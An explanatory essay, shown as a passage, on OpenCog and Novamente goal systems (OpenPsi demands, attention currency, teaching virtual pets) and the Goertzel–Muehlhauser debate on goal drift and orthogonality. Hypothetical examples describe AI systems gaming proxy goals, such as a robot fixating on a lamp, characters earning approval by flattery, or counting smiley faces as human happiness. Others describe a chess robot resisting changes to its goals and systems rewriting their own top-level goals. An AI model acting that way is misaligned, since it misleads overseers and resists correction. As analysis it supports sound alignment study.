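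### OpenPsi and measured needs

The promise system explains how a top-level goal spends its currency, but not why the goal should have 60 units one day and 5 the next. The project addressed this with OpenPsi, which adapted the psychologist Dietrich Dörner's Psi theory and ideas from MicroPsi, an AI system that Joscha Bach built on the same theory. Zhenhua Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller described OpenPsi in a conference paper in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings edited by Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011).

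OpenPsi starts with "demands", quantities that code measures continually, such as the system's alertness, the novelty of what it perceives and the reward it gets from teachers. Each demand has a target range and a matching top-level goal. The goal has no STI while the demand is within its range. When the demand leaves the range, the goal's STI rises, which gives the system more of this currency to use on fixing the problem.

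For example, if a robot's surroundings are varied enough, its novelty goal has no short-term importance (STI) and the system puts no effort into looking for new experiences. If the robot then stays in an empty room for a long time, the goal becomes urgent and starts giving STI to exploration.

The designers still strongly influence what the system does, because they choose the demands, the target ranges and the period over which the system averages each measurement. In the book, Goertzel and colleagues suggest giving one demand separate short-term and long-term goals. An agent that wants to surprise Bob could show him something now, or study for a month and surprise him much more. A goal based only on today's results would favor the first option.

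OpenPsi also measures "pleasure" by comparing how satisfied the top-level goals are with how satisfied the system expected them to be. The designers have to choose how to average over several goals, and the book notes that different formulas could produce different "personalities". Suppose one system satisfies its two goals at levels of 0.9 and 0.1, and another satisfies both at 0.5. The ordinary average is 0.5 for both. If the formula squares the levels before averaging and then takes the square root, the first system scores 0.64 and the second still scores 0.5, so the formula rewards doing very well on one goal while neglecting the other.

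Other settings, called modulators, adjust the system's overall behavior. The "selection threshold" can send extra currency to the goals that had the most in the previous cycle, which makes the system more likely to continue what it is doing. "Activation" can send currency to procedures that involve physical action or finish quickly.

In their 2011 paper, Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller reported that their team was using OpenPsi to control a virtual dog. They found it easier to create agents with realistic-seeming motives and emotions than it had been with OpenCog's earlier set of behavior rules, though they described this as a qualitative impression. They also said that OpenPsi's contribution was hard to evaluate rigorously, because the intelligence of the whole agent matters most.

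Cai, Goertzel and colleagues (2013) tested the model more formally in a journal article, *OpenPsi*. They used it to control a virtual robot in a game world inspired by Minecraft and simulated three scenarios. They concluded that the robot's emotions fitted the circumstances "quite well". They also reported evidence of three phases that Lewis's theory of emotion predicts, in which an event triggers an emotion, the emotion strengthens itself, and it then settles into a stable state. *Dynamics of a computational affective model inspired by Dörner's PSI theory* (2012) had reported only "hints" of these phases.

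These results suggest that measured needs can produce plausible emotions in a game character. They are much weaker evidence about goals, because a character can show suitable emotions and still choose actions badly. A better test would compare a system that funds its procedures through requests for service with one that uses a simpler rule, by measuring how well each achieves the same goals.

### An invented example: will the dog fetch?

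The simplest such rule is a weighted sum. This example uses invented figures for a virtual dog that has three top-level goals, with 60 units for pleasing its owner, 30 for finding novelty and 10 for saving energy. The dog can fetch a ball, explore or rest. For each action, the calculation multiplies each goal's units by the probability that the action will achieve the goal, and then adds the results:

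$$\text{score}(a) = \sum_g w_g \, p(g \mid a)$$

| Action | Please owner (60) | Find novelty (30) | Save energy (10) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch | 0.8 × 60 = 48 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 51 |
| Explore | 0.1 × 60 = 6 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 33 |
| Rest | 0 × 60 = 0 | 0 × 30 = 0 | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 |

Fetching has the highest score, so the dog fetches.

Under OpenCog's documented rule, the system would probably make the same choice, but it would pick a goal first rather than add up what each action does for all three goals. Pleasing the owner is feasible and has the most currency, so the system would look for the best procedure for that goal and choose fetching, which has the highest probability of success.

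The two methods can choose different actions when one action serves several goals fairly well. Suppose the dog can also go for a walk with its owner, which has a 0.7 chance of pleasing the owner and a 0.6 chance of providing novelty. The walk's weighted sum is 42 + 18 = 60, which is higher than fetching's. Under the documented rule, the system has already chosen the goal of pleasing the owner, and fetching is still better for that goal if both actions take the same effort, because its chance of success is 0.8 rather than 0.7.

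The documented rule can partly account for such overlaps. If another goal has already put the walk in the pool of active procedures, using it to please the owner as well takes little or no extra effort, so the system might prefer it to fetching. But this result depends on what is already in the pool, unlike the weighted sum, which uses only the current figures.

In the weighted sum, the units measure how much each goal matters. In OpenCog they also work as a budget, so a goal with little currency can still fund a procedure that costs little. If resting costs 2 units, the dog's energy goal can pay for it even though the owner goal has six times as much to spend. The execution manager would then have to handle two funded actions that the dog can't do at the same time, fetching and resting. The book says the manager would use reasoning and memory to avoid harmful combinations, but doesn't give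 a formula for settling such conflicts.

With OpenPsi, each goal's currency would change as the dog acts. Suppose several rounds of fetch satisfy the dog's demand for its owner's approval, and that goal's currency falls from 60 to 5 while the others stay the same. The new sums are 7 for fetching, 27.5 for exploring and 9 for resting, so the dog goes exploring. Once it has found enough novelty, the novelty goal's currency might fall from 30 to 3. The sums would then be 4.3, 3.2 and 9, and the dog would rest. The dog's choice changes because the urgency of its goals changes, while the probabilities stay the same.

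The probabilities should also change with the context. Fetching may have a good chance of providing novelty in an unfamiliar park but almost none in the dog's own garden. The documented rule includes the context, but the OpenPsi code was simpler. If several rules used the same action for different goals, the code treated those goals as related and counted the action as serving all of them, even when it had selected only one of the rules. In June 2019 a developer questioned this in a report titled *OpenPsi assumption of context-free goal fulfilment seems incorrect*, because one action can affect goals very differently in different contexts. The developer asked whether the assumption came from Psi theory or from one particular use of the code.

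In the dog's case, the shortcut could make the system expect novelty from fetching at home because of a rule about fetching in the park. The system could then credit its novelty goal with progress it hadn't made.

### Activity that no goal requests

Much of OpenCog's activity would not start with a goal. Goertzel and colleagues call this activity spontaneous or "ambient". They say goals should control some of the system's activity, and in some cases a substantial portion, but they don't set a fixed share.

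An atom can also receive currency without a request for service, either as wages or from an associated atom. For example, when the dog fetches a ball, the atom for the ball may pass some STI to a memory of the beach where the dog once lost a ball. The system is then more likely to process the beach memory, although no goal has promised currency for this.

The distinction therefore depends on where the funding comes from. Processing is goal-driven if a chain of promises leads from a top-level goal to the procedure, and ambient otherwise. The same behavior can be either. For example, a dog's wandering is goal-driven if its novelty goal funds the search, but ambient if it happens because a modulator has sent currency to any procedure that involves movement.

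The scheduler gives more time to processes that have earned more STI, but any process with enough LTI runs at least once every set number of cycles, even if it has done nothing for the current goals. This prevents a strong goal from taking up all the processing time.

In *CogPrime*, Goertzel argues that a mind needs both goal-directed and spontaneous activity. His example is an agent that has to build a surprising structure out of blocks. It will do better if it has already played with blocks without any purpose, because it will have learned what holds together and what falls down. The task may also lead it to discover new patterns, which it can explore the next time it plays. If the system spent all its resources on current goals, it might lack the knowledge it needed for later ones.

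Ambient activity makes it harder to predict the system's behavior from its top-level goals. During unstructured play, the system might discover a new way to please Bob, which it could then fund as a subgoal. The book also allows for implicit goals, which the system works toward loosely without necessarily representing them with an atom. An agent might keep returning to the blocks because many associations lead there, even though "play with blocks" is not one of its explicit goals. This habit would have no chain of promises behind it, so someone who checked only the goal atoms and their funding would miss it.

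## How were goals built up from reward and experience?

The designers of Novamente and OpenCog planned to give each system a few goals and let it develop the rest, partly by reasoning about what would serve those initial goals and partly by learning from how people responded to it.

### Feelings as internal sensors

In Novamente, goals start from measurements of the system's own condition. *The Novamente Artificial Intelligence Engine* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) calls the atoms that take these measurements FeelingNodes. One might track how much memory is free, and another how much the system has learned recently. The system can combine these into a more complex feeling. A GoalNode is also a sensor, but it can measure something much narrower, such as whether the system has answered a particular question.

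The motivational system centers on the goal of maximizing Satisfaction, a feeling node that sums up the factors the programmers initially treat as desirable. Such a system could also have the Friendliness node from Goertzel's 2002 draft, but it would reliably put Friendliness first only if the programmers gave Friendliness enough weight in the Satisfaction formula.

The choice of factors matters because the system can raise some of them in unhelpful ways. If free memory counts as desirable, the system can improve its score by forgetting. Also counting recent learning would discourage this, but then the programmers have to decide how to weigh learning against free memory.

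Goertzel and Pennachin did not expect the Satisfaction node to contain everything that would satisfy a mature system. They distinguished it from "happiness", a large pattern of atoms that tend to be active together. The node is an important part of this pattern, so activating it would probably activate the rest, though not always. They compared the node to the biology of pleasure in people, which underlies human satisfaction but is not the same thing, since satisfaction also depends on expectations and on how other people will feel. If Novamente developed in a similar way, its programmers would have written the node but not the pattern that developed around it.

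Much of this was still planned. Goertzel and Pennachin's chapter lists logical inference and the updating of importance among the processes that already existed. Creating procedures that are expected to satisfy a goal, and carrying them out, are on a separate list of planned additions.

### How credit reaches the steps behind a success

When a system achieves a goal, it has to work out which of its many recent steps helped, a problem AI researchers call credit assignment. Novamente's designers used links that represent causes to do this. Each atom also has a "recent utility", which measures how much value the system has lately gained from processing it.

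An atom that builds up a lot of recent utility gets a higher long-term importance (LTI). In Novamente, LTI also acts as a resting level. An atom's importance falls toward this level when nothing is keeping it up, and the fall slows as it gets closer. A procedure that has often led to success therefore remains easy to find long after its latest success. The system also alters and combines successful patterns to produce new ones to try.

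Goertzel later recast credit assignment in economic terms in *Virtual Easter Egg Hunting* (2006), a thought experiment about an agent in a simulated 3D world. In a July 2008 mailing-list message, he named this paper as the source of the ideas behind OpenCog's attention allocation, in which useful atoms earn wages.

An invented example shows why credit is hard to assign. A virtual dog goes through 20 trials and gets praise in 10 of them. It fetched the ball in 10 trials and got praise in 9 of those. It barked in 16 trials and got praise in 8 of those. If the system credits every action that came before praise, barking gets almost as much credit as fetching, 8 against 9. Suppose that it instead compares the trials with and without each action:

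$$\text{fetching: } \frac{9}{10} - \frac{1}{10} = 0.8 \qquad \text{barking: } \frac{8}{16} - \frac{2}{4} = 0$$

Barking now gets no credit, because the dog was just as likely to get praise without it.

OpenCog can make this comparison with its reasoning methods. But a success at fetching would still draw some attention to barking through the attention economy, because the two have often been important together. The system would then be more likely to consider barking again, even without inferring that barking works.

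### Subgoals from inference and from praise

The system can use inference to come up with something new, whereas credit can only strengthen things it has already done. A dog that has pleased its owner by fetching balls might infer that fetching slippers would please him too, and adopt that as a subgoal. In a 2015 article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Goertzel described much of OpenCog's reasoning as this kind of inference. To estimate whether an action will achieve a goal in a given context, the system first has to estimate many other things, from what it is seeing to general facts about the world.

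Praise affects the system through goals it already has. Goertzel noted that reinforcement would affect an OpenCog system if it had a goal such as helping people to be pleased and fulfilled. Such a system would treat "good dog" as evidence that fetching serves the goal, whereas a system without such a goal would only record the sound. A teacher therefore gives the system evidence about how to pursue an existing goal rather than directly installing a new one.

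A subgoal can still become independent of the goal it came from, as with the robot that keeps visiting Bob's kitchen after forgetting why. Habit can have the same effect without any forgetting. One of Novamente's principles is that the system should reinforce patterns that have been valuable for its goals and make them more habitual. If a pattern stops being valuable, the habit may take time to fade and can influence what the system does in the meantime.

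Goertzel and Pennachin also allowed for larger changes, writing that an intelligent system's goals may change through "goal drift" or the system's own deliberate activity, since some goals may encourage the system to modify them.

### Supplied goals as seeds

By 2015, Goertzel was describing the goals that programmers supply as "initial seeds" around which an OpenCog system forms its own goals. His provisional list had eight. Joy, growth, choice and continuity came largely from his own ethical writings, with continuity included to balance growth. For practical reasons he added novelty, human pleasure and fulfillment, people's pleasure in the AI itself, and self-preservation. Each system would give these eight goals its own weights.

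He thought ordinary language was usually the best way to specify such goals, because human values are ambiguous in much the same way. The programmers would also tell the system not to give the exact wording too much weight. If they had a mathematical formula, they could offer it as a first suggestion for achieving the goal.

Novelty was his example of a goal with a plausible formula. He didn't choose a particular one, but a standard measure from information theory is

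$$\text{novelty}(x) = -\log_2 p(x \mid \text{everything observed so far})$$

An observation with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits of new information, and one that the system could have predicted with certainty carries none. The probability is hard to find. A room with 20 switches has more than a million possible settings, and any combination of them, now or in the past, might help to predict what happens next. The system can't check every possibility, so it would learn rough substitutes for the formula that work in particular situations. Goertzel wrote that the system would actually pursue these substitutes rather than the formula.

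Suppose a household robot estimates novelty by counting changes in its camera image. This is a sensible substitute, because a new room usually produces more changes than a bare wall. Then someone installs a lamp that cycles through eight colors in a fixed order, one per second. At first, each color carries 3 bits of information. After a few minutes, the robot can predict the next color with 99% confidence, and each one carries only about 0.0145 bits. If the robot spent a minute exploring a new room instead of watching the lamp, it could see ten changes, each with a probability of 1/16 and so worth 4 bits.

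| One minute spent | Changes counted | New information by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Watching the lamp | 60 | 0.9 bits |
| Exploring a new room | 10 | 40 bits |

A robot with a goal of seeking novelty sits in front of a lamp. The lamp is six times as novel as the room by the robot's count, but the room is more than 40 times as novel as the lamp according to the formula.

The robot may also have no reason to correct the mistake. Goertzel pointed out that the system has to choose how much attention to give to improving its substitutes, and that a bad substitute can make improvement look pointless. If the robot stops to check its method, its camera image doesn't change, so it scores the check as having zero novelty. The designers could force it to spend a fixed share of its time on checking, but according to Goertzel, its subgoals would still influence how it did so. For example, the robot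 might use the time to get better at detecting faint changes of color.

For novelty, a partial remedy would be to calculate the formula exactly in a few small, randomly chosen cases and compare the results with the robot's count. A check that happened to include the lamp would expose the error. Checking is harder for "human pleasure and fulfillment", where Goertzel expected the same kind of problem, because nobody has a formula for it. If a robot judges fulfillment by how often people smile, it can compare smiles with what people tell it, but what people say is also only a substitute for fulfillment.

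Goertzel accepted this risk because he thought the same flexibility would let a system absorb the complexity of human values. He was even willing to let it change its top-level goals. He argued that a very advanced mind forced to keep goals written by much more primitive minds might develop a contorted psychology to work around them. He thought people had done something similar with the goals evolution gave them, citing romantic love and birth control among his examples. Birth control also shows how far a substitute goal can diverge from the original, since it lets people pursue sex without the reproduction that sex evolved for.

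### Teaching virtual animals

The team had planned from the beginning to teach Novamente through experience, but first needed a working memory and learning system. In *Experiential Interactive Learning with Novamente*, Goertzel (2004) wrote that about half of the design existed and that teaching had not yet begun. He aimed to give the system a full working knowledge of English and to teach it to improve parts of its own source code, including the algorithms that control its thinking.

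The first lessons would be much simpler, such as going into another room and bringing back the first red object there. Goertzel described several ways to teach this. The system could try different procedures and get feedback on each, a teacher could break the task into steps in English, or the teacher could program some of the steps and leave the system to learn the others. For language lessons, he borrowed a method from parrot training in which one person plays the teacher and another plays a model student for the parrot to copy.

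He also wanted the early lessons to encourage Friendliness. Most tasks would involve helping people or other Novamente systems, so that the system would learn to cooperate as it learned to think. Novamente systems would also be able to share perceptions and feelings with each other, which he hoped would produce empathy.

The team later demonstrated something narrower. In *An Integrative Methodology for Teaching Embodied Non-Linguistic Agents*, Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues (2008) used imitation, reward and correction to teach behaviors to virtual animals in the online world Second Life. The teacher provides examples of a behavior, and the software then searches for a small program that produces it. The software uses the examples to estimate how good each candidate program is, and the teacher's rewards to evaluate those the animal tries. The teacher can also correct the animal while it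 is acting.

To learn to fetch, for example, the software might generate a thousand candidate programs and rule out most of them because they never bring the ball back, which the examples require. The dog would try only a few of the rest, and its owner would reward the best attempt. The examples save the owner a lot of work, because a person would soon tire of judging a thousand attempts.

The software could search for programs in two ways. In hill climbing, it makes small changes to a program and keeps the ones that help. In probabilistic evolutionary learning, it finds what the successful programs have in common and uses this to generate new ones.

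The company Novamente had a demonstration virtual pet by March 2008, when the team presented its work at the first conference on artificial general intelligence. The Kurzweil Library's *Virtual pets can learn just like babies* (2008) summarized a report that the company would release the pets to users later that year. Novamente planned to pool what the pets learned on its servers, so that a trick one pet had learned would be easier for the others to learn.

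The company had partly scripted the pets' behavior and goals, though the software could also reason out new ways to achieve its goals. The demonstration is therefore evidence that a person can teach such a pet new procedures by example and reward, but not that a system can develop good goals of its own. Deb Roy, an AI researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, liked the ideas but asked what results showed progress over earlier, similar attempts. A demonstration alone can't answer that question because it doesn't compare the method with any other.

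### From tricks to values

Goertzel and Joel Pitt proposed teaching ethics in a similar way in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (*Journal of Evolution and Technology*, 2012). They wrote that nobody could guarantee an advanced AI would behave ethically, but that people could improve the odds. Some of their advice is about making the goal system stable and hierarchical, and most of the rest is about education.

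Goertzel and Pitt argued that people use several kinds of memory when they make ethical judgments. Someone who sees a child crying may remember a similar occasion, feel some of the child's distress, think of a rule about helping, and kneel down out of habit. A system that had learned only the rule would lack the other kinds of memory. They therefore wanted an OpenCog system to begin with a goal of seeking its teacher's approval and to practice making choices in realistic situations. The teacher would reward or reproach it and explain why. When another person was upset, the atoms representing that emotion would enter the system's attentional focus, so that it would take the feeling into account.

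Teachers would match the lessons to the system's stage of development, covering sharing before abstract ideas of justice. They would also have to follow their own principles, because the system would remember what they did as well as what they said. If the system noticed an inconsistency, it could ask about it and might learn that a principle was subtler than it had thought.

Goertzel and Pitt planned to begin in a game world, where the AI could watch how its teacher treated other players. Later it might learn from many people at once over the internet, giving more weight to feedback about characters that others accepted socially. They suggested measuring acceptance by how often other people came back to interact with a character. Return visits are another proxy, though, and a character could earn them by flattering people.

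People also disagree about values. To handle this, Goertzel and Pitt drew on a method that had helped South Africans negotiate a peaceful end to apartheid, in which opponents explored possible futures together in detail. Goertzel and Pitt hoped that online versions could produce a blend in which all sides recognized the essence of their own views. *Reframing Ethical Theory, Pedagogy, and Legislation to Bias Open Source AGI*, from 2015, defends a similar approach. It argues that negotiation and conflict resolution offer a better framework for the task than mainstream ethical theories, because those theories look for universal and absolute judgments.

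These were proposals for later systems. The virtual characters the team was running in 2012 had demands such as energy, certainty and the company of others. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they had not chosen these demands to promote friendliness.

In his 2015 article, Goertzel predicted that a well-taught system would roughly share its teachers' values, but with fewer inconsistencies. For example, people tend to care far more about a starving child in front of them than about one on the other side of the world, and he did not expect the system to share this bias. He acknowledged that his list of goals closely matched his own values, and that people who preferred older traditions would be less happy with the result.

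### What the examples leave open

Yudkowsky had raised a general objection to teaching by reward in June 2006, in a mailing-list message to the AI researcher Bill Hibbard. Hibbard wanted a superintelligence to learn to recognize human happiness and treat it as its reward. Yudkowsky replied with a well-known story about a neural network that was supposed to detect camouflaged tanks. The photographs with tanks happened to be taken in different weather from those without, and the network learned to recognize cloudy days.

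Hibbard considered such cases trivial failures of intelligence. He argued that a superintelligence would recognize people's emotions at least as well as people do, so a tiny picture of a smiley face would not fool it. Yudkowsky agreed that it could tell the picture from a person, but argued that it might still put the two in the same category.

He gave the example of an AI that learns from three human smiles, labeled as good, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, labeled as bad. Later it comes across tiny smiley faces. A rule that counts only human smiles as good fits all the training examples, but so does one that also counts the smiley faces. The AI can't tell from the new pictures which rule the teacher had in mind, so it needs further information that it had before it saw them.

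Even in tiny cases, an enormous number of rules fit the examples. Nine black or white pixels can form 512 images, and if a teacher labels 15 of them, $2^{497}$ ways to label the rest remain. Any learning method has to favor some of these labelings over others. Yudkowsky argued that more computing power does not make it favor the ones the teacher would, and that a neural network "the size of a planet" would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

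By then, Hibbard had changed his proposal so that the system would keep learning what happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. Yudkowsky answered that the system might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as agreement.

Goertzel's proposals partly answer this objection, which was not written about Novamente. Explanations, shared activities and a teacher's conduct all provide information that rewards leave out. If a robot has learned that people smile when they are fulfilled, a conversation about why someone smiles politely at a funeral would rule out many mistaken ideas of fulfillment. But the robot also has to learn the meanings of the words in that conversation from examples, and those examples again fit more than one meaning.

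Goertzel's case of the two starving children raises the same difficulty. Teachers who help the nearer child first may have a bias they would like to lose, or they may believe people have special duties to those close by, and their behavior is the same either way. Goertzel expected the system to treat the preference as an inconsistency and drop it, but that conclusion would come as much from the system's own tendency toward consistency as from its teachers.

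Correction works best when the teacher can see the mistake, as when a virtual dog brings back a shoe and its owner withholds the reward. But if a system's idea of fulfillment differs from its teacher's only in situations neither has met, the system will give the right answer in every lesson and the teacher will have nothing to correct.

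## What did Goertzel object to in utility-function models, and what was the reply?

Goertzel's plan to give an AI a few seed goals and teach it the rest put him at odds with the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky was a researcher. The institute and Goertzel's company, Novamente, had jointly paid for the start of OpenCog in 2008. Goertzel became the institute's director of research, but by 2010 he was only an adviser. When he wrote about OpenCog on his blog that year, commenters who shared the institute's views told him they hoped the project would fail, because they believed an AGI without a proof of its safety would kill everyone.

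Goertzel replied that October with *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). The "Scary Idea" was his name for the claim that anyone who builds advanced AGI without a provably safe design will very probably end the human race. He agreed that AGI could do this but not that it probably would, and he complained that nobody had set out a clear argument for the claim. Luke Muehlhauser, by then the institute's executive director, debated him in a written exchange that began in January 2012 and ended that May with *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012).

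In both places, Goertzel objected to a view of the mind that often comes with utility functions, rather than to their mathematics. In this view, the goal and the machinery for achieving it are separate parts, so a designer could swap the goal without changing the intelligence. He used this view himself. His definition of intelligence, achieving complex goals in complex environments, requires only that the goal be complex, and he told Muehlhauser that the definition guided his practical work. He also thought it missed something important, but he had no crisp alternative.

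### Random minds and designed minds

Since he could find no written argument for the Scary Idea, Goertzel put one together from conversations and online posts. It had four premises:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
- Once an AGI is intelligent enough, it is fairly likely to improve itself very quickly, and people would have little hope of stopping it.
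- If this happens to an AGI without a provably friendly design, the result will probably not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise "reasonably plausible" but doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust because they have changed through history and take many forms. He considered rapid self-improvement possible, but very unlikely before a system had clearly reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual.

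In 2012 Goertzel argued that the premise about random minds was also irrelevant. He recalled that Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute had used it in 2010 while guest lecturing in his class at Rutgers University. He had answered that nobody wants to build a random mind. He and others wanted to build one that had friendly-looking goals and a roughly human-like architecture but was more inclined than people to act rationally, then raise it carefully and bring it into society. By his account, Salamon fell back on the much weaker claim that the risk was above zero.

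Muehlhauser did not defend the argument from random minds, and Goertzel's answer to it is sound. A mind chosen at random would almost certainly not share human values, but that is no reason to doubt that a designer could build one that does. The premise that human values are fragile is harder to dismiss, because a small error can make even a careful design fail. Muehlhauser relied on this premise in April 2012, when he argued that a superhuman AGI would almost certainly pursue something other than what people want, because what people want is complex and fragile, and people themselves are confused about it.

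Goertzel agreed with part of this. In the 2010 post he had called human value "nebulous and fuzzy and ever-shifting", and said that nobody knew how to turn an everyday idea such as safety into the precise goal that a mathematical proof would need. Muehlhauser concluded that designers would probably get the goal wrong, while Goertzel concluded that they should teach values through shared experience rather than rely on a formula.

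The exchange did not settle who was right. Human values have developed only in human brains, so their history is weak evidence that they are robust. An AI might generalize differently from the same lessons, as in Yudkowsky's example of the tiny smiley faces. Goertzel proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, studying their ethics, and developing a theory before going further. This would provide evidence that neither man had, but it could miss mistakes that appear only in more capable systems.

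### What do explicit goals cost?

Goertzel doubted that explicit goals alone could drive a highly intelligent system. He told Muehlhauser that pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation compared with many other intelligent processes. A real system would therefore also depend on implicit processes, which interact with the world without deliberately referring to a goal.

Looking ahead in chess can take a lot of computation. Suppose a player has 30 legal moves in each position and looks ten moves ahead, five for each side. That gives about 590 trillion sequences, and a computer that checked a billion per second would need almost a week to check them all. In practice the player relies on habits, such as castling early, and may choose many moves without thinking about checkmate.

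Goertzel made a related point about probability theory, which Muehlhauser regarded as the ideal for reasoning under uncertainty. One standard justification for it, by the physicist Richard Cox, assumes that a reasoner who can reach a conclusion in several ways will always get the same estimate. A robot could do this when forecasting the weather from clouds and a barometer, but a mind with millions of beliefs has far too many ways of reaching conclusions to check them all. Goertzel argued that only a mind with unlimited computing power could meet Cox's condition.

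Muehlhauser replied that finite minds can approximate the ideal, and that science has succeeded because it approximates the ideal better than faith or tradition does. Goertzel answered that no theorem identifies the best way to reason when computing power is severely limited. The method that most resembles the ideal may not work best. For example, a chess program that examines every move resembles a perfect player more closely than one that ignores most moves, but the selective program can look further ahead and may win. Muehlhauser did not answer this point directly, but repeated that the ideal was provably optimal with infinite computation, which Goertzel had not disputed.

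The AI researcher Steve Omohundro, whose work Muehlhauser cited throughout the exchange, also recognized the problem. In a November 2007 talk, included on the same page as the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he called doing all this with limited computation "the central practical question".

Goertzel therefore had good reason to say that explicit goals take a lot of computing power, but this doesn't show that a system will abandon them. The chess player's habits are implicit, yet she keeps them because they help her win, and she will still take a forced checkmate when she sees one. Goertzel also inferred from limited computing power that a highly intelligent system would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He thought safety might be provable only for a design that needs too much computing power to build, such as his own GOLEM. He based these views on neuroscience and his own design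 work, and didn't give the argument in detail.

### Drift and the chess robot

Goertzel also suggested that real systems drift from their goals because explicit goals take resources. His example was a superintelligence with the goal of reshaping every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. He had a "strong intuition" that a real system would drift away from this goal, but said he had no rigorous argument for it.

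Muehlhauser thought such a machine would probably keep its goal because, as Omohundro had argued, a system judges any change to its goals by the goals it has now. Suppose a chess robot values only the number of chess games it wins, and someone offers to make it value checkers too. It might expect to win, say, 1,000 games of chess if it refuses, or 500 of chess and 500 of checkers if it accepts. The altered robot would be satisfied with the second result, but the present robot counts only chess, so it refuses. Omohundro compared this to a person who can foresee being blissfully happy as a crack addict and still decides not to try the drug.

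The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which Muehlhauser preferred as a statement of the case. Bostrom called this tendency "goal-content integrity". It applies only to final goals, not subgoals.

Both men allowed exceptions. In a talk at the 2008 conference on artificial general intelligence, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro gave three:

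- A system might have a strange goal about its own goals, such as wanting its stored utility function to read zero.
- It might delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, if it never expected to need that part.
- It might adopt a real desire for revenge, and let others see it, so that they would not dare to attack.

Bostrom added that an agent might change its goals because others prefer it to have different ones. Omohundro's later paper *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) also describes agents under pressure. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction.

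The reply gives a system a reason to protect its goals, but Goertzel was talking about drift that might happen without any decision to change. Protection would have to be extremely reliable to prevent it. Suppose each rewrite of a system has a 99.9% chance of preserving its goal, independently of the others. The chance that the goal survives 1,000 rewrites is then

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

For a 99% chance of survival, each rewrite would have to be about 99.999% reliable.

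People are the obvious example of intelligent beings whose goals drift. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), the mathematician Olle Häggström examined four possible weaknesses of the framework, including "the messy case of human motivations". Bostrom acknowledged that people often seem happy to let their values change. For example, someone may decide to have a child while expecting to care about the child much more later. Bostrom suggested that this may often be because people don't know exactly what their final goals are.

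Omohundro thought a self-improving AI would be different because it could inspect and state its goals. Even if its designers had buried the goals in an algorithm, it would realize that its future versions would also modify themselves, and it would want to make its present goals clear before they did. Omohundro therefore warned that if designers don't choose a utility function, the system will eventually choose one for them. This warning bears directly on designs like OpenCog.

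The disagreement is about whether a system's explicit goals would control how it modifies itself. Omohundro's argument works if they do, but Goertzel doubted that they fully would. Goal drift alone would not have supported his optimism, since a system could drift away from kindness as easily as from a goal involving Mickey Mouse. He also needed a reason to expect intelligent systems to end up with better goals.

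### Can a goal be stupid?

Goertzel's proposed reason was that some goals are stupid in themselves. He told Muehlhauser that filling the universe with Mickey Mouses was stupid because it was "out of harmony with the Cosmos". Muehlhauser said he did not know what this meant. By either man's definition of intelligence, a machine that reshaped molecules very effectively would be intelligent. Muehlhauser preferred to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", but he was happy to use another definition or avoid the word, as long as they both knew what they were discussing.

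This didn't fully settle the disagreement, because Goertzel wasn't only arguing about a word. In March he took what he called a "rough stab" at defining a stupid goal as one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with after interacting freely with the world and changing its top-level goals in light of experience. Calling a goal stupid in this sense is a prediction about how minds develop. Someone could in principle test it by building many such systems and seeing which goals they reach, but Goertzel gave no evidence for it. In 2010 he had been more tentative, writing that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with the universe that discourages harm to others, but that he was no more certain of this than of the opposite.

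Muehlhauser then cited Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Bostrom treated intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach an end, and a search for good plans can serve any end. He allowed that a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

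Goertzel accepted that the thesis might be true, but asked why anyone should care what is possible "in principle". He proposed an alternative, the Interdependency Thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are in practice highly and subtly interdependent". On this view, each level of intelligence would make some goals much more likely than others.

The two theses can both be true, because Bostrom's is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, and Goertzel's is about how common they will be. Similarly, people of any height could in principle be good at basketball, but professional players are mostly tall. In a footnote, Bostrom limited his thesis to logical possibility and said it did not imply that any particular goal would be easy to build in. But he also made a practical claim, that building a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the digits of pi would probably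 be technically easier than building one that values human welfare. Goertzel was right that Bostrom gave no evidence for that claim there.

Goertzel's counterargument was also weak. He suggested that calculating pi doesn't need superintelligence, so a system with this goal would probably replace it with a less idiotic one. But a simple goal can use unlimited ability. A reader commented below the dialogue that people already devote themselves to pi by inventing algorithms, proving theorems and building computers.

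Another reader had made a more general point in 2010, in a comment on *Goertzel on Friendly AI*, the economist Robin Hanson's response to the Scary Idea post. The reader argued that a pocket calculator already keeps the problem separate from the machinery that solves it, and that nothing prevents engineers from making the machinery far more powerful while keeping this separation. Hanson was skeptical of Friendly AI for other reasons. He expected competition to produce future minds with values unlike ours, and saw little point in trying to coordinate soon to prevent it.

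In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong later argued that if people can build human-level AI at all, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they build directly or indirectly. If Armstrong is right, the Mickey Mouse machine is possible in practice as well as in logic. The stupidity of its goal would no longer be enough to rule it out. Goertzel could still argue that nobody would build it, or that a system raised as he proposed would not become it, but he would need evidence about the systems people are likely to build.

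### Do shared means depend on competition?

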